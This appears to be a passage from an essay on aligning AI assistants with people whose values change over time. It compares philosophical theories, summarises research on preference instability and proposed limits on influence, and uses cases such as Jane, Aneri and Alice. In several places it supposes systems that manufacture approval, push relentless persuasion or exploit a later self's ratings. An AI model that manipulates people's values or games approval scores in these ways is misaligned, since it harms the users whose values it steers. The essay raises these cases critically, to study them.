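The main philosophical answers are advice to a person about her own choice. Each tends to go wrong in its own way when used as an instruction to an AI system that learns.

| Answer | What the learner would do | How it goes wrong |
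|---|---|---|
| The present self decides | Learn what she values now and act on it | Freezes old values if it never updates |
| Higher-order preferences decide | Help her to acquire the values she wishes she had | Acts on wishes she has borrowed from others or would drop on a second look |
| The later self decides | Choose what she will be glad of | Manufactures approval |
| Paul: choose for the sake of discovery | Offer new experiences to anyone who seems curious | Has no reason to stop short of harmful ones |
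| Callard: aspiration | Support her efforts to learn a value | Mistakes a passing wish for aspiration |
| Pettigrew: weighted average | Combine the ratings of all her selves | Depends on arbitrary weights |

Most of these faults also arise when a person follows the advice herself. Someone who decides by her present values can become rigid, and someone who reasons that she will be glad of a choice later can talk herself into having a child at fourteen. But she makes the mistake once and bears the consequences herself. A learning system can repeat it with every user, and its score may improve as it does so.

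Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's proposal makes significant progress, but they point out that setting new weights at every step could produce inconsistent plans. They also ask, much as Moss does, how anyone could separate the weights from the utilities. Bob's rating of a life as a happy believer may already include how much he cares about being happy in that way.

Higher-order preferences are hard to express in their model, because a reward function rates the system's actions and what happens next in the world, but not a change from one reward function to another. Giang's wish to be less serious can therefore appear only indirectly, for example as a high rating for the system's suggestion that he call Gail. The researchers say it may help to let people rate changes in their own values directly. This seems right, because a learner could then distinguish someone who would welcome a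 change from someone who would merely be content afterwards. Giang would rate a move towards Gail's values highly, and Aneri would rate a move towards conformity poorly.

### Answers that change without any influence

A learner also has to tell whether a person's values have changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, such as years of life to be gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The study had five sessions over up to two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the position of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the researchers analysed 404 who had passed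 the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed most when each patient had several points in his favour. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session and measured how closely that person's models agreed across sessions. They then split people at the median on each measure and found that 147 were relatively stable on both and 153 were relatively unstable on both.

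Next they trained three kinds of AI model to predict people's choices. When each person had their own model, the error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for the doubly unstable group than for the doubly stable group. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together, but that model did worse than the individual models in every group.

Higher error doesn't prove that the models had missed a change in anyone's morals. If a man randomly gives one answer to a question 80% of the time and the other answer 20% of the time, even a perfect model of him will be wrong 20% of the time. The researchers found stronger evidence of change when they trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the doubly unstable group, errors increased with the number of questions since training, clearly so for three of the four training sessions. Random answers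 would have made the error high but steady. Something about these people's choices was changing, though it may have been their patience rather than their morals.

Other participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. A developer would want to follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone can't show which it was. In their view, whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, neither or an average depends on why the person changed. For people still making up their minds, they suggest presenting more cases and following the preferences that eventually form.

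The participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions over a few days, so the study can't show how values change over a career. But many changed their answers even though nobody was trying to influence them. People's answers to a company's questions could also change from one month to the next without its assistant's influence. To find out whether the assistant is altering their values, the company needs a comparison group and some repeated questions, as researchers studying police recruits do.

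### What a music service can tell about Jane

Jane and Brad, the two students in the music appreciation class, use the same music service. Both play the assigned symphony on Sunday evening, stop it during the slow movement, and listen to pop for the rest of the week. A system that learned from this record would correctly infer that they enjoy much the same music, but it would miss that Jane is trying to change her tastes.

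Each way of scoring the service would then fail her differently. If it is scored by her values at the start or at each moment, it should stop offering symphonies. If it is scored by her final values, it should look for the quickest way to win her approval, perhaps a playlist of the catchiest two minutes from each of forty symphonies. She might love the playlist and never learn to follow a whole movement. Jane would refuse the playlist if she understood this, just as she would refuse a good grade that taught her nothing. Brad would be delighted with it, but neither has yet had the chance to accept or refuse it.

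The service could quickly tell Jane and Brad apart by asking whether they want the highlights or help with following the whole piece. Supporting Jane would then mean treating her boredom as a sign of where she needs help, rather than as a reason to recommend fewer symphonies. It would also mean using a standard other than her own ratings, such as her teacher's judgment or the accounts of people who learned to love the same music. The service should also make it easy for her to stop.

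A person's word isn't enough either. Someone who says on New Year's Eve that she wants to love opera may have forgotten by the next day, and a service that took her at her word would still be playing it months later. It would be better to offer her a little opera and ask again in two weeks. But *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people often form a preference while answering a question about it, and that the wording affects the result. "Are you still committed to learning opera?" makes it awkward to say no, while "What would you like to hear tonight?" makes it easy to forget the goal. To find out whether she is still trying, a service could ask both questions on different days.

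The young woman joining a cult would pass most of these checks, since she is as sincere as Jane. A learner that supported every sincere effort would remind her about meetings. An assistant can't tell whether the cult has anything to teach, but it may notice that she has stopped writing to her sister and is asking how to sell her flat. If it does, it should at least ask whether she has talked to anyone outside the group.

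### Setting limits on influence

If no single score is safe, developers could keep an imperfect score and limit what a system may do to raise it. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should try to increase a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five limits:

* Inner coherence: it should not cause too much conflict among her short-term wants, practical goals, commitments and values.
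* Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, she should not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
* Bounded influence: her preferences should not end up too far from where they would have been under some baseline, such as very little intervention.
* Epistemic integrity: the system should not be expected to increase the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
* Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

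Reflective endorsement relies on the later self's values, because Kanwal and Tran assess it from the person's preferences at the end of the period. The woman whom the assistant has persuaded to love filing would pass this test because she has no regrets, and so would the cult recruit after thirty years. Kanwal and Tran say that other versions are possible, such as requiring approval over a stretch of time, but someone who had been successfully persuaded would pass those too.

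The other limits have to catch these cases. If the messages about filing contain falsehoods, epistemic integrity forbids them. If they are merely relentless, bounded influence has to catch them. Unlike Pettigrew's closeness weights, bounded influence also catches gradual persuasion, because small steps still add up to a large distance from the baseline.

But the formula adds up the distance in every period, so a lasting change uses up more of the allowance than one that fades. If a tutoring system raises Jane's liking for symphonies by 3 points for fifty weeks, that counts as 150. A trick that raises her liking for a brand of shoes by 3 points for one week counts as 3. They also cap the distance in any one period and describe this as a limit on the speed of change. As written, the cap limits how far she can ever get from the baseline, however slowly she changes.

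A different baseline can fix this. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline in education might be a human tutor, which would make Jane's progress count as normal. But whoever picks the baseline decides which changes are acceptable, and the formula only applies that decision. They criticise ParetoUD for favouring inaction, and admit that a baseline without intervention fails people whose present preferences come from something like addiction or discrimination. They also accept that deciding which changes are improvements requires further value judgments. Their framework usefully makes those judgments visible, but someone would still have to decide whether Aneri may become a conformist.

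### The standards of a good assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether AI should be aligned to preferences. They argue that preferences can't guide an assistant that helps with every part of life, because preferences depend on context and change over time. They recommend aligning a narrow tool to standards that suit its task, and a general assistant to an ideal of a good assistant that the people it affects negotiate and agree on.

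Human careers advisers already work in roughly this way. A good one tells Aneri what police training tends to do to people, asks how she feels about it, and puts her in touch with officers who had the same doubts. The adviser doesn't get a commission from the police, and doesn't calculate whether Aneri's present self or her later self should take priority. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without any theory of changing selves.

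This approach gives the decision to whoever agrees the standards, rather than to either of Aneri's selves. They can then forbid the daily messages about filing without first settling whose rating of filing is correct. But different roles permit different amounts of pressure, and a running coach may shout things that a librarian may not. Diana could reasonably ask her assistant to behave like a coach at seven in the morning and like a librarian for the rest of the day. The same question then arises on a smaller scale, because the assistant must follow either the Diana who made this request or the tired one who now wants to cancel it. Companies that profit from attention will also want a say in what a good assistant does.

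A developer could tell an assistant to help people in ways they would endorse on reflection. This would be good guidance for most requests, but it fails when a person's values may change, because it doesn't say when the reflection takes place. Aneri might reject conformity on reflection today and approve of it on reflection in ten years. A clearer instruction would say that the assistant must not set out to change someone's values unless she would accept both the change and the method now, given a full description of each. If her values change for other reasons, such as her work, her friends or a book, the assistant should follow her new ones. This gives her present self authority over what the assistant does to her, but not over what she later becomes.

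It would still leave the case of Alice and her fast food. She asked the assistant to hold her to the values she had, not to change them. An assistant could avoid the position in which the Russian put his wife by asking Alice, when she gives the instruction, how she would like to be able to cancel it. She might decide that she must ask on two consecutive days. If she asks on Tuesday night when she is hungry and again on Wednesday after a good lunch, the assistant should order the food, provided that it hasn't tried to influence her answer in between.
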